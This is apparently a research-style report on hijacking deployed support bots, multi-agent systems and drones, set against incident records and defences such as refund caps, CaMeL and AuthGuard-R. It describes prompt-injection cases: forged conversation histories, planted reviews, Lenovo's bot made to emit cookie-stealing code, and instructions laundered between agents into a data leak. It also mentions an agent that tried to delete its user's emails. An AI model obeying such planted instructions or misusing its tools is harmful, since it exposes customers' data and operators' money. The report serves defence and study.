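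A planted review stays in the bot's reference material and can affect any customer just by their asking an ordinary question about that product, while a forged history affects only the conversation of the person who forged it. Most of the plugins didn't record which text they had given the model, so a shop's owner would have trouble finding the planted review.

### Repairing the record

A company can prevent forged histories by keeping the conversation on its own server and accepting only the newest message from the browser. Alternatively, it can leave the history in the browser and sign each message with a secret key, much as MAVLink signs orders to a drone, so the server can recognise any message it did not issue. Neither fix requires a better language model. An attacker can still type anything into the chat, so the success rates for ordinary messages still apply.

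Kaya and colleagues told the makers of all eight plugins about the problem in October 2024. The maker of the most popular one had moved the history to its server by December. About half of the 8,000 sites used that plugin, so that count predates the fix. The maker also changed its standard system prompts to forbid coding, probably because users had reported such abuse. Another maker replied that some of its features depended on changing earlier messages, and only added a warning that appears when its software detects a forgery. The others either did not reply or had not acted by publication.

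A simpler fault in one plugin put the site owner's secret key for OpenAI's service in every visitor's browser, where anyone could copy it and run up the owner's bill without using the bot. More than 130 sites were using the plugin, and its maker had only partly fixed the fault after two warnings.

### Eurostar checked one signature

Signing messages works only if the server checks every signature. Eurostar, which runs trains between Britain and mainland Europe, had a support bot that received the whole conversation from the browser each time. A filter checked each new message and signed the ones it approved. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) reports that the server verified only the signature on the latest message. Ross Donald of the security company Pen Test Partners kept that message harmless, altered earlier ones, and got the bot to reveal its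 system prompt and the name of its model.

If a signature covered only a message's words, checking every signature would not stop a visitor from building a false history out of messages that the filter had approved in different chats. An attacker can replay a genuine order to a drone in much the same way. The signature therefore also has to cover which conversation the message belongs to and its position in that conversation.

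Donald also found that the bot's replies could place working code in the chat window and that the server accepted made-up identifiers for conversations and messages. He thought an attacker might combine these faults to plant something in another customer's chat, but he did not test this. Hackaday's *Great trains not so great AI chatbot security* (2026) notes that his attack could affect only his own session and that he reached no other customer's data.

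Eurostar told City AM (*Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed*) that the bot was an experimental service with no access to other systems and that all customer data was behind a login. If so, the headline overstates what the tests showed. *Eurostar chatbot analysis*, by mldangelo, makes the same criticism of the original findings, which include no unauthorised action and no harm to another user. Donald mainly argued that the same faults would become serious once the bot could handle bookings or personal details. The plugin tests support him, because forged histories made tools easier to misuse.

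Eurostar handled the warning badly. Pen Test Partners reported the flaws on 11 June 2025 and wrote again a week later, but got no answer. After nearly a month, a colleague of Donald's contacted Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn. Eurostar had meanwhile outsourced its reporting system and could find no record of the warning. At one point it suggested that the researchers were attempting blackmail, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*. Eurostar later told City AM that it had dealt with any issues "promptly", which is hard to reconcile with those dates. Pen Test Partners published its findings on 22 December, after confirming that Eurostar had made repairs, but Donald wrote that he still didn't know whether the repairs were complete.

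### When a bot's reply runs as code

Web pages are written in HTML, which can contain small programs as well as text and links. If a site puts a bot's reply into the page as HTML, the visitor's browser may run any program in the reply. Programmers call this cross-site scripting. Websites had this problem long before chatbots existed, for instance when a forum displayed a visitor's comment without first making any code in it harmless.

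In Donald's tests on Eurostar's bot, the code ran only in his own browser, but code from Lenovo's support bot, Lena, could reach somebody else's. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how its researchers got Lena, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, to include a hidden program in an answer about a laptop. Lenovo's server saved the answer with the rest of the conversation. If the customer then asked for a human, a support worker would open the conversation and the worker's browser would run the program.

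The program sent the researchers a session cookie, which is data a website gives a browser after login so the user doesn't have to enter a password on every page. Anyone who copies a support worker's cookie may be able to enter the support system as that worker, without a username or password. Cybernews warned that an intruder could then read other customers' current chats and perhaps old ones. The researchers also thought an intruder might be able to get further into Lenovo's network, but they did not try this.

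The worker's browser was a confused deputy in this attack, because it used the worker's access to the support system on behalf of a program that a stranger had arranged. The worker only had to open the conversation, which is part of the job, and did not need to click on anything in it or believe anything false.

The researchers had to get Lena to write the program, so training the model to refuse would have made the attack harder. It would be safer for the website to treat every reply as plain text, so that the browser displays any code as harmless characters. If the company wants links or bold type in replies, the software can allow those and remove all other formatting code. Cybernews also recommends using the browser's controls to restrict which programs a page may load. These measures work even if an attacker can make the model write anything.

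Lenovo confirmed the flaw and said it had taken corrective action. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) records that Lenovo patched it. Cybernews demonstrated the theft of session cookies but did not report that any criminal had used the method.

### Several bots on one platform

Many companies build their bots on another company's platform, and a fault in that platform can let someone with power over one bot take control of others. Google's Dialogflow CX had such a fault. The platform lets developers add their own blocks of code to a bot, and Google runs that code on its servers. According to *Rogue Agent* (2026), a report by the data-security company Varonis, all the bots with such code in the same Google Cloud project ran it in one shared environment. A project holds a customer's related services, so the bots exposed to this fault through one another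 would normally belong to the same company.

Anyone with permission to edit one of these bots could replace part of the program that ran the code for all of them. They could then read customers' conversations with the other bots and send messages that seemed to come from those bots, such as a request to re-enter a password. The altered program would keep running even if the attacker later restored the first bot's settings.

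A stranger at the chat window could not exploit this flaw. The Hacker News' *Rogue Agent Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack Google Dialogflow CX Chatbots* (2026) stresses that the attacker needed edit rights on a bot that used custom code. An outsider would first have had to steal the login of someone with those rights, and the flaw made such a login much more valuable to an attacker. A company might let a contractor edit a bot that only gives opening hours, without realising that the contractor's login could also give access to the bot that discusses customers' insurance.

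This is close to full seizure on the scale of control set out earlier, because the attacker runs their own program on the machine that hosts the bots. The takeover doesn't involve the language model, so no amount of training the model would stop the attacker from sending customers a false request for a password, which the attacker could do without the model writing it.

Varonis reported the flaw to Google in November 2025. Google issued a first update in April 2026 and finished the repair in June, and Varonis published its findings on 7 July. Neither company knew of any attack that had used the flaw. In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), a Google spokesperson said customers did not need to do anything, but Varonis wrote that both companies recommended checking past changes to bots for anything suspicious. Checking is sensible because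 Google's logs did not record the replacement of the shared program. The missing records also make the lack of known victims weaker evidence that no attack took place.

Dialogflow CX had another critical flaw at about the same time. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026) describes a missing authorisation check in the feature for importing a bot's instructions. The flaw could let a logged-in user with certain roles gain further powers and perhaps take over the whole project. Google patched it on 15 March 2026. In both cases, someone with limited rights could gain much wider ones, and a company that reviewed only its bot's conversations would have been unlikely to notice.

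### What each system trusted

| Case | What the software wrongly trusted | Did the attacker have to deceive the language model? | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | An email address supplied by the person asking for a reset | No, if Meta's explanation is right; many press reports describe a tricked bot | Yes, with up to 20,225 accounts affected |
| Website plugins | The visitor's copy of the conversation | Yes, but forgery made it easier | Probably some free use of bots for coding |
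| Eurostar | Earlier messages whose signatures the server never checked | Yes, to reveal the system prompt | None found |
| Lenovo's Lena | The bot's reply, displayed as code | Yes, to make it write the code | None reported outside the researchers' test |
| Dialogflow CX | Anyone who could edit one bot that used custom code | No | None known, but the logs would not have recorded the key change |

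## What do incident records show, and what do they miss?

Incident records show that strangers have hijacked bots and done harm with them, but not how often this happens. The main public records collect software flaws, leaks of personal data, drone sightings or news stories about AI, so they include a hijacking only if it also falls into one of those categories.

### What puts an event on record

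The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harm involving AI, which its editors compile mainly from news reports. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five requirements for a new entry: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the two, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge the causal link, editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without the system.

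The guide's example of a security incident is a support chatbot that someone manipulates into transferring control of an account, which closely resembles press accounts of the Instagram takeovers. Editors usually file researchers' demonstrations not as incidents but as "issues", a separate category for harm that hasn't yet occurred or become known. An attack that a built-in safeguard stops usually doesn't count as an incident either, because near harm counts only when something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a bank employee halting a transfer. The database will therefore contain few attacks that a bot's own safeguards stopped.

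On 16 November 2026, the highest incident number on the front page of the AI Incident Database was 1828. This number only approximates the total because editors sometimes merge duplicate entries. Only a small part of the collection concerns hijacking. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries that editors added from May to July 2026, with 11 in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse and 27 in a group for scams and impersonation.

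Even those 11 are not all hijackings. In the first 122 entries in the roundup, as they stood on 11 August, two titles describe a successful hijacking. One is the Instagram case. In the other, someone reportedly used a Morse code message to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. A third title describes an attempt in which a petition to a Brazilian labour court contained hidden instructions for an AI system. Other entries in the group involve an agent that tried to delete its own user's emails and criminals who used AI to attack ordinary computer systems. A search by title can also miss hijackings whose titles don't make them clear.

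The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger monitor that gathers news stories automatically. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* separates incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, up from about 17,629 in mid-September. These totals cover every subject. The December hazards include Elon Musk's warnings about human extinction and the Greek prime minister's advice to students about deepfakes. The monitor labels entries by attributes such as industry, type of harm and what the AI system does, but none of the labels on its entries singles out hijacking.

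The line between incidents and hazards is also unreliable for security flaws. The OECD classed the Lenovo chatbot flaw as an incident, on the grounds that the harm was real "or at least the vulnerability is actively exploitable". But the OECD's own definition makes an exploitable flaw a hazard, and its monitor labelled one of the entry's 11 articles that way. The Immersive Labs study of chatbots was recorded as a hazard. The OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) covers another research demonstration, and its explanation mentions only harm that could plausibly follow. A count of OECD "incidents" would include some demonstrations and leave out others.

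### Flaws, breaches and drone sightings

Vulnerability databases list product flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. One example is the entry for unsigned MAVLink orders in the PX4 autopilot. At the end of October, OffSeq, which tracks such entries, estimated a 0.9% chance that attackers would exploit the flaw within 30 days, higher than the estimate for 61% of catalogued flaws. The estimate is for any exploitation at all, not for an attack on a particular drone. OffSeq's sensors had recorded no attack traffic, but they would be unlikely to detect someone sending orders to a nearby drone by radio.

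Breach notices to US states record exposures of personal information. They can supply dates and numbers that a company might not otherwise publish, but hijackings are hard to find in them. Meta's notice to the Maine Attorney General describes the Instagram breach only as "Other", and the clearest sign that AI was involved is the file name of an attached letter. A bot that pays undeserved refunds may expose no personal information, in which case the shop has no such breach to report.

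Drone records mostly concern what people do with their own drones. DroneSec's *Drone Incident Summary* (2026), which covers April, groups events under headings such as strikes, trespass, surveillance, narcotics and other contraband. Its map shows prison deliveries, flights near airports and drones that drop grenades, but no label describes an outsider taking over somebody else's drone. According to one label, a Burmese attack drone "lost control" and crashed in Thailand, which could have many causes. The summary has a "Cyber/Modifications" category, but the name seems broad enough to include changes owners make to their own drones. For 56% of the month's incidents, the summary also doesn't state whether anyone seized the drone.

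Maps of satellite-signal interference, which usually draw on airliners' broadcasts, can show when and where aircraft had trouble navigating. They don't show which drones were in the area, what signals those drones accepted or where they went. Interference on a map is therefore evidence that attackers had an opportunity to hijack drones there, but it can't be used to count hijackings.

### What studies of the records have found

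*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 entries from the AI Incident Database, all about systems in real use between 2019 and 2025. Unreliable outputs and bias were the most common failures, and the paper argues that academic research often focuses too much on deliberate attacks. The records can't fully support that criticism, because a customer who gets a wrong answer may complain, while a successful attacker has good reason to stay quiet. The classification also puts prompt injection under "misuse", together with deepfakes and disinformation, so the misuse total would not show how many agents outsiders had hijacked.

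Studies also define security differently. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) compared 1,130 incidents up to December 2024 with AI companies' policies for reporting flaws. It notes that the database covers discrimination and misinformation as well as the usual concerns of computer security, which are keeping data secret, correct and available. Anyone who treats all its entries as security incidents will count many events that had no attacker.

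*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares six publicly documented prompt injection attacks on deployed systems along nine dimensions. It argues that the danger depends on the task the user has authorised and the system around the model, as well as the planted instruction. Whether a user or a filter can see and understand the instruction also matters. Most defences and benchmarks treat prompt injection as a single threat, which leaves whole classes of attack untested. Six cases are too few to show which class is most common, but they illustrate why a single total for "prompt injection" would be hard to interpret.

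A tracker at MIT uses a language model to classify everything in the AI Incident Database. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) checked this method on ten incidents, which two experts classified separately before agreeing on a joint answer. Several models matched the joint answer on severity of harm at least as well as the experts had matched each other. That standard was low, since the experts' agreement scored only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tracker's results are more useful for broad trends. MIT found that systems for generating images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents, so the overall total depends heavily on deepfakes.

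### Ten cases compared

The table classifies ten cases by how the outsider got in, how much control they gained, what harm followed and how good the public evidence is. The last column separates attacks that deceived a language model from attacks that didn't need to.

| Case | Way in | Control gained | Harm | Strongest evidence of the attack | Had to deceive a language model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
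| RQ-170 drone, 2011 | Sensors, after jamming of the command link | Steering, as claimed | Loss of the aircraft | Attacker's claim | No |
| Hornet Mini drone, 2012 | Sensors | Between deflection and steering | None | Researchers' demonstration | No |
| Police quadcopter, 2016 | Command link | Full seizure | None | Researcher's demonstration | No |
| Chevrolet dealer's bot, 2023 | Conversation | Steering of its replies only | Embarrassment | Attacker's claim | Yes |
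| Lenovo's Lena, 2025 | Conversation and surrounding software | Steering | None reported outside the test | Researchers' demonstration | Yes |
| Patterned umbrella, 2025 | Sensors | Steering | Crashes of test drones | Researchers' demonstration | No, it deceived a tracker |
| Misleading signs, 2025 | Sensors | Steering | None | Researchers' demonstration | Yes |
| Rēzekne oil depot, 2026 | Sensors, as alleged | Deflection or steering, as alleged | Four damaged tanks | Government assertion | No |
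| Instagram accounts, 2026 | Surrounding software | Steering | Up to 20,225 accounts affected | Operator's admission | Disputed |
| Dialogflow CX, 2026 | Surrounding software | Close to full seizure | None known | Researchers' demonstration | No |

These cases are hand-picked and cover all four ways in, so their proportions don't estimate how common each attack is. Another reader might also grade the control differently, particularly where only one side has given an account.

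Six of the ten cases are demonstrations. Of the other four, two rest on an attacker's claim and one on a government's assertion. The fourth, Instagram, is the only case in which the operator admitted that outsiders had abused its system. None of the ten rests on an official finding of a hijacking, and the Estonian inquiry into the Auvere crash did not produce one.

Three of the ten attacks required deceiving a language model, and six did not. The Instagram attack also required it if the press accounts are right and Meta's account is wrong. Of the four attacks on bots, only two clearly depended on deceiving the model.

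The Instagram case is the only one that shows how long abuse lasted. According to Meta's dates, the breach began 44 days before it was discovered. The demonstrations involved no criminal abuse, and the remaining cases were single flights or a public joke. One case is not enough to establish how long hijackings usually go unnoticed.

### How a hijacking drops out of the record

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between an event and a public database. Someone has to be able to detect the harm and recognise that AI caused it. A record has to survive and reach someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definitions. The losses multiply. If 70% of events got through each filter, the share that reached the database would be

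0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12

or about one in eight. The 70% is only an illustration, and the real figure will vary from filter to filter.

If a shop's bot pays refunds for lamps that were never broken, the shop may notice only a slightly higher refund bill. If it does notice the false refunds, it may blame ordinary fraud, and it may already have deleted the chats that would show otherwise. Even a shop that works out what happened has little reason to tell anyone, since the news could embarrass it and attract imitators.

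Larger companies have similar reasons for silence. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what companies told the US financial regulator. When a filing did not cover the relevant risk, the researchers could not tell whether the incident had cost nothing or the company had left out the cost. Their sample also excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Outside researchers can fill some of these gaps, but responses like Eurostar's suggestion of blackmail, which Hackread reported, could discourage them.

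Secrecy removes evidence about military drones at several stages, as with Latvia's classified report on Rēzekne and the missing flight data for the RQ-170. Armies may also hide a successful attack, either because they lost the drone and don't want to reveal a weakness or because they captured it and don't want the enemy to fix the fault.

According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, incident databases are most likely to include harm to consumers that is dramatic, new and clearly due to AI, with victims who speak English and complain publicly. A bot that says something ridiculous fits much of that description. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 352*, for example, users got a Remoteli.io Twitter bot to repeat whatever phrases they chose. People who hijack a bot for fun post the screenshots themselves, unlike those who use one to quietly collect refunds.

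The same publicity creates duplicate reports. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a March 2026 count of 5,499 reports in the AI Incident Database, covering 1,366 incidents. Counting each report as a separate incident would overstate the total about fourfold, and famous incidents would be overcounted the most.

Editors' choices about where to search also affect incident totals. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, then searched back through the local press and added a group of older cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. A similar search through reports on retail fraud might produce an apparent rise in hijacked support bots even if attackers' behavior had not changed.

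### Why the counts cannot give a rate

To know how likely a hijacking is, we would need a number to divide by:

success rate = successful hijackings ÷ attempts

risk per agent = successful hijackings ÷ agents in service

Incident records include only some hijackings, and they don't show how many attacks were attempted or how many drones and bots were in use. No public source counts every attempt to mislead a support bot or every drone that flies through false signals. Suppose the number of recorded hijackings doubles in a year while the number of bots grows fourfold. The recorded risk per bot has halved, but journalists who look only at the records would report a doubling. If journalists also became twice as likely to cover each case, the true number of hijackings may not have changed.

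Atherton and McGregor warn against using incident counts to compare safety without a sound measure of exposure. A company may have many entries because it has many products or because reporters pay attention to it. They add that a product can change a great deal while keeping its name, so entries from different years may concern different systems.

Accident rates are easier to calculate in aviation, which inspired the AI Incident Database according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Regulators know roughly how many flights take off, so they can calculate accidents per million flights. Tests on AI agents also record the number of attempts. NIST's report on the large red-teaming competition, for example, gives both attempts and successes. But the organisers recruited the attackers and chose their goals, so a shop can't use the results to estimate how many of its own customers will try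 the same thing.

### What a useful report would contain

Public databases mostly hold enough detail to sort incidents into broad types. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that insulted minority groups, which an entry attributed to "distributional bias". That label does little to help an engineer find the fault. For a hijacking, investigators would need at least the following:

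| Question | Support bot | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and in what order? | Everything the model received, and every tool request it made | Every order the drone received, with raw satellite and motion-sensor readings |
| Which check failed? | What the software verified before it acted | Whether the drone authenticated its orders, and which fail-safe took over |
| What was the system at the time? | Model version, system prompt and permissions | Autopilot version, receiver and settings |
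| How long did it last? | Dates of first misuse, discovery and repair | Start and end of the false signals or orders |
| How large was the exposure? | Successful and failed attempts, and total conversations | Flights through the affected area, and how many went off course |

For a bot, the report should also state what the legitimate user had asked for and whether that user could have seen the planted instruction. *The Devil is in the Context* found that these details separate attacks that otherwise look alike. The report should give a source for each fact. A company's own log is stronger evidence of what its software did than of what the attacker intended.

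*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* quotes a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code would report the chain of events and a root cause analysis of serious incidents to the authorities. The code is for companies that develop general-purpose models, so it normally wouldn't cover a shop that runs a support bot or a firm that flies parcel drones.

Full reports would contain material that helps attackers, such as the exact wording that misled a bot. An investigator could keep that material confidential and still publish the cause, the dates and the number of attempts. Failed attempts deserve particular attention because companies can often find them in their own logs, and publishing the total gives attackers little help.

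## What limits the damage once an attacker controls an agent's input?

If some hostile input will eventually get through, the damage depends on limits that the input can't change. A refund cap in the payment software still applies when an attacker has completely hijacked the language model, and a drone can't fly farther than its battery allows, whatever commands it receives.

### Two hundred attempts and one cap

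Suppose a support bot resists 99% of attempts to get an undeserved refund. An attacker who makes 200 attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

To bring that 87% below 5%, the bot would have to fail in fewer than one attempt in about 3,900.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, each with the same 1% chance of success whatever happened before. Real attempts rarely are. Someone who keeps sending a message the bot always refuses will do worse than the formula predicts, while someone who learns from each attempt will do better. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that rewrote planted instructions based only on how often earlier versions had worked. Against an agent using GPT-4o-mini and a filter that had stopped every standard attack, it succeeded 28% of the time with six rounds of rewriting for each target.

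Now suppose the shop's payment software refunds each verified account at most $50 every 90 days unless an employee approves more. The most an attacker can take in that period is

maximum loss = cap × number of verified accounts the attacker controls

If refunds are capped at $50 per account, an attacker with one account can get no more than $50 from 200 attempts, even if the bot agrees to every request. This limit doesn't depend on the success rate or on whether the attempts are independent. Without a cap, an attacker who finds wording that reliably works could get a $400 refund 200 times and take $80,000.

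An attacker with 40 verified accounts could still take $2,000, so the cap works best when extra accounts are hard to get. A daily total across all accounts would limit the loss further. The payment software must keep the running total itself and update it before paying, or two simultaneous requests could both use the same allowance.

### Fewer powers and outside checks

A bot should have only the powers its job requires. The lamp shop's bot needs access to the current customer's orders, but not to other customers' orders. A refund tool that can only return money to the card used for the purchase is safer than one that can pay any account, because an attacker can't use it to send themselves somebody else's refund.

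Ordinary code outside the model should then authorise each request. When the model outputs a refund request, the code takes the customer's identity from the login, not from the model's output. It checks that the order belongs to that customer, that the lamp arrived within the last 30 days and that the refund is within the cap. These checks still apply if the customer has manipulated the model. They also prevent the confused deputy problem, because the tool uses the customer's rights to a refund instead of the shop's general power to pay.

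The code can't catch a customer who lies about a lamp arriving broken, but the cap limits what the lie can cost.

Some actions need confirmation through a contact already on file. Before changing a password, the software can send a code to the phone number on the account before the conversation began. The Instagram takeovers show why that contact has to come from the company's records. The software also has to keep an attacker from changing the contact itself, for instance by notifying the old address and waiting several days before sending codes to the new one. Confirmation protects customers from strangers who don't have their phones, but it doesn't protect the shop from a customer who cheats using their own account.

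### Planning before reading

Permission checks may not stop an attack that misuses actions the agent is allowed to take. For example, an employee might ask an agent to summarise a customer's ticket that contains an instruction to email the shop's customer list to an outsider. If the agent is allowed to send emails, the software needs a way to check whether the employee asked for this one.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this by separating the agent's plan from the text it reads. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the design, which would handle the ticket like this:

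1. A planning model sees the employee's request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the ticket. It writes a short program to fetch the ticket, summarise it and send the summary to the returns team.
2. A second model reads the ticket and writes the summary. It has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter, which is software that carries out the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each tool request it can apply a security policy, such as a rule that customers' details may go only to staff.

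The planted instruction could make the summary misleading, but it couldn't add an email to the plan. It could still influence a choice the plan already contains. If the program alerts the safety team whenever a ticket mentions a fire, an attacker can trigger the alert by mentioning one.

### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Other research teams have tested CaMeL, mostly on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026) compare it with their own designs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tests it on the banking tasks with its security policies on. Peters-Gill and colleagues, including Shumailov, turned the policies off and divided each job among several agents.

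| Test | Set-up | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentSys* | GPT-4o-mini | 0%, against 30.7% without a defence | 30.0%, against 63.5% without a defence |
| *SecureClaw* | 629 attacks and 97 ordinary tasks | 0% | 29.9%, against 60.8% for SecureClaw |
| Garby and colleagues | Banking tasks, with policies on | 0% | 37.5%, about half the rate with policies off |
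| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Five models, with policies off | 0.2% on average, against 12.9% without a defence | 21.6 percentage points lower on average, in a separate test of industrial tasks |

CaMeL stopped almost every attack in these tests, but it often failed half the ordinary tasks, mainly because the agent has to choose its steps before it sees the data. If it finds halfway through that it needs another record, it can't add a step to fetch one. Strict policies can also block legitimate tasks.

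The performance loss seems to shrink as models improve. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, lost 13.4 percentage points on the industrial tasks, compared with 21.6 for all five models. Stronger models may be better at planning in advance for several possible results.

An attack may still be possible when these tables show no successes. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw none in 949 attacks, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of 0.4%. At that rate, 200 independent attempts would have a 55% chance of at least one success. The better reason to rely on CaMeL is that its planning model is never given the planted instruction, so rewording the instruction shouldn't help. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, even against their adaptive attacker, though it also reduced the agent's ordinary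 work the most on four of the five models.

That protection depends on the interpreter. Garby and colleagues found ways for secrets to escape the interpreter's tracking. For example, which branch a program takes can reveal a private value without copying it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing CaMeL's restricted version of Python with a simpler language built for security, because some Python features make it hard to guarantee where information can flow.

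A partial version of CaMeL may not protect an agent at all. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified CaMeL-style check on computer commands and found almost no change in attack success. The study did not run the full design, so the result is only weak evidence about CaMeL itself, but it suggests that operators should test the version they have installed.

### When one agent instructs another

A group of agents can still be hijacked even if each one uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another sent notifications, and a third coordinated them. The first agent treated an instruction planted in the database as data and passed it on without following it. The coordinator then included the instruction in a written request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated it as a trusted order, and the agent emailed the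 applicants' information to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, so that the receiving agent's planner never reads the data. It eliminated the remaining 0.2% of successful attacks but lowered the completion rate for industrial tasks by another 3.2 percentage points. A shop whose chat bot passes cases to a refunds bot would need the same separation.

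Agents that operate websites by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because they have to read untrusted content to know where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to such agents, which then use 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Some altered images still got past its strictest additional check, even though the researchers had set that check to be sensitive enough to raise many false alarms.

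### Requests that hand over the decision

Separating instructions from data can't help much when the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says. Garby and colleagues' own agent, RANDORI, resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked it to make the payment described in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, so the agent paid the wrong person even though it followed the user's instruction correctly.

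Ma and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger scale. Attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, but no more than 63.9% when the user named the action. A shop can reduce this risk by asking its agent to "summarise this ticket" instead of "deal with this ticket".

CaMeL has a more basic problem in customer service because it trusts the user's request, and the person typing into a shop's chat may be the attacker. If the planning model reads the attacker's message, it may write the plan the attacker wants. CaMeL can protect an honest customer from a malicious product review, but the shop still needs permission checks and caps to limit what an attacker can do through the chat.

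The shop could instead write the plan itself and treat everything the customer types as data. That would give much stronger protection, but the bot would work more like a menu and could do little with requests the shop had not expected.

### Boundaries and batteries

For a drone, the closest equivalent to a refund cap is a geographic limit enforced by the flight controller. The operator sets a boundary before takeoff, and the controller rejects any order to cross it. The check should apply to orders from both the pilot's radio and an onboard language model, and nobody should be able to move the boundary over the radio link during the flight.

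A boundary enforced by the drone's controller limits what an attacker can do with false orders, but not necessarily with false satellite signals. Sharifi and colleagues cite research showing that satellite interference can cause drones to cross their boundaries. The controller compares the boundary with the drone's reported position, so if that position is 500 metres east of the true one, the drone can fly 500 metres past the western boundary without triggering the limit.

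A second source of position can reveal an error in the first, but it is of little use unless the two fail independently. Two checks that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their failures are independent. A second satellite receiver doesn't fail independently, because the same false signals can capture both.

A drone's battery limits how far it can fly, whatever signals an attacker sends. A drone with 10 minutes of charge and a top speed of 15 metres per second can travel at most 9 kilometres in still air. An operator could shorten that distance by flying with less spare charge, but the drone would then have less time to deal with wind or find a safe place to land.

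### Hover, land or return?

When a drone detects suspicious input, the best response depends on which input it can still trust. Returning home by satellite may be reasonable if the drone has lost only its command link, but not if its satellite position is suspect. The usual responses all have situations in which they are wrong:

| Response | What it needs | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | A reliable position and enough battery | A drifting false position pulls the drone along as it tries to stay still |
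| Land | Safe ground below | The drone is over a busy road, or over a thief who is jamming it to get the parcel |
| Return home | A reliable position and a clear route | A false position brings the drone down somewhere other than home |

Suppose a delivery drone is halfway across a wide river, with four minutes of battery left, when its satellite position starts to disagree with its motion sensors. If it hovers, it may drift and then fall into the water. If it lands, it will land in the water. If it returns home using the false position, it may miss the riverbank where it launched.

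The drone would do better to head for the nearer bank by compass and motion sensors, then use its camera to find a clear landing place. Motion sensors may be too inaccurate to find a doorstep, but a riverbank is a much larger target. The operator would have to plan for this before the flight and make sure the drone could do it without satellites or a pilot.

Attackers can also exploit a predictable fail-safe. If a drone always lands when its link fails, a thief can wait beneath its route with a jammer. Adapting the response to the location makes this harder but gives the operator more behaviour to test.

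### A hijacking that breaks no safety rule

A drone can avoid collisions and stay within its speed limit while delivering a parcel to a thief. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) calls this "safety-compliant mission hijacking" and gives the example of a hospital robot sent to deliver medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera picks up a notice saying that the station is closed and that deliveries should go to Station 103. The language model changes the route, and a safety check approves the new one because nothing on it is dangerous, even though the operator never authorised that destination.

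AuthGuard-R, a design proposed in September 2026 for robots that use language models as planners, adds a separate authorisation check. The operator first approves a structured version of the mission and signs it with a secret key. The signed mission specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, limits on things such as speed, and an expiry time. The language model can propose how to carry out the mission but can't change it.

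Before each action, one check compares the proposed action with the signed mission, and another tests whether it is physically safe. The robot acts only if both checks pass. The authorisation check also records where information came from. The planner can use text seen by the camera as evidence that Station 101 is closed, but only a newly signed mission can change the destination.

The software converts each proposal to a standard form before checking it, so the decision doesn't depend on how the model phrased its plan. Wording can affect robots unexpectedly. Huang and colleagues cite research in which "pick up the red ball" and "grab the red ball" could produce different behaviour.

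### How well did the two checks work?

Chepuri and Srivastava ran 240 attacks on two language models. Some used fixed instructions, and others adapted them to the model's earlier responses.

| Planning model | Followed fixed attacks | Followed adaptive attacks | Unauthorised actions the check rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 23 of 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 86 of 86 |

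AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 unauthorised actions that the models proposed. In a separate test, a safety check alone accepted all 11 hand-written unauthorised actions. Adding the authorisation check blocked all 11 while still allowing seven legitimate actions.

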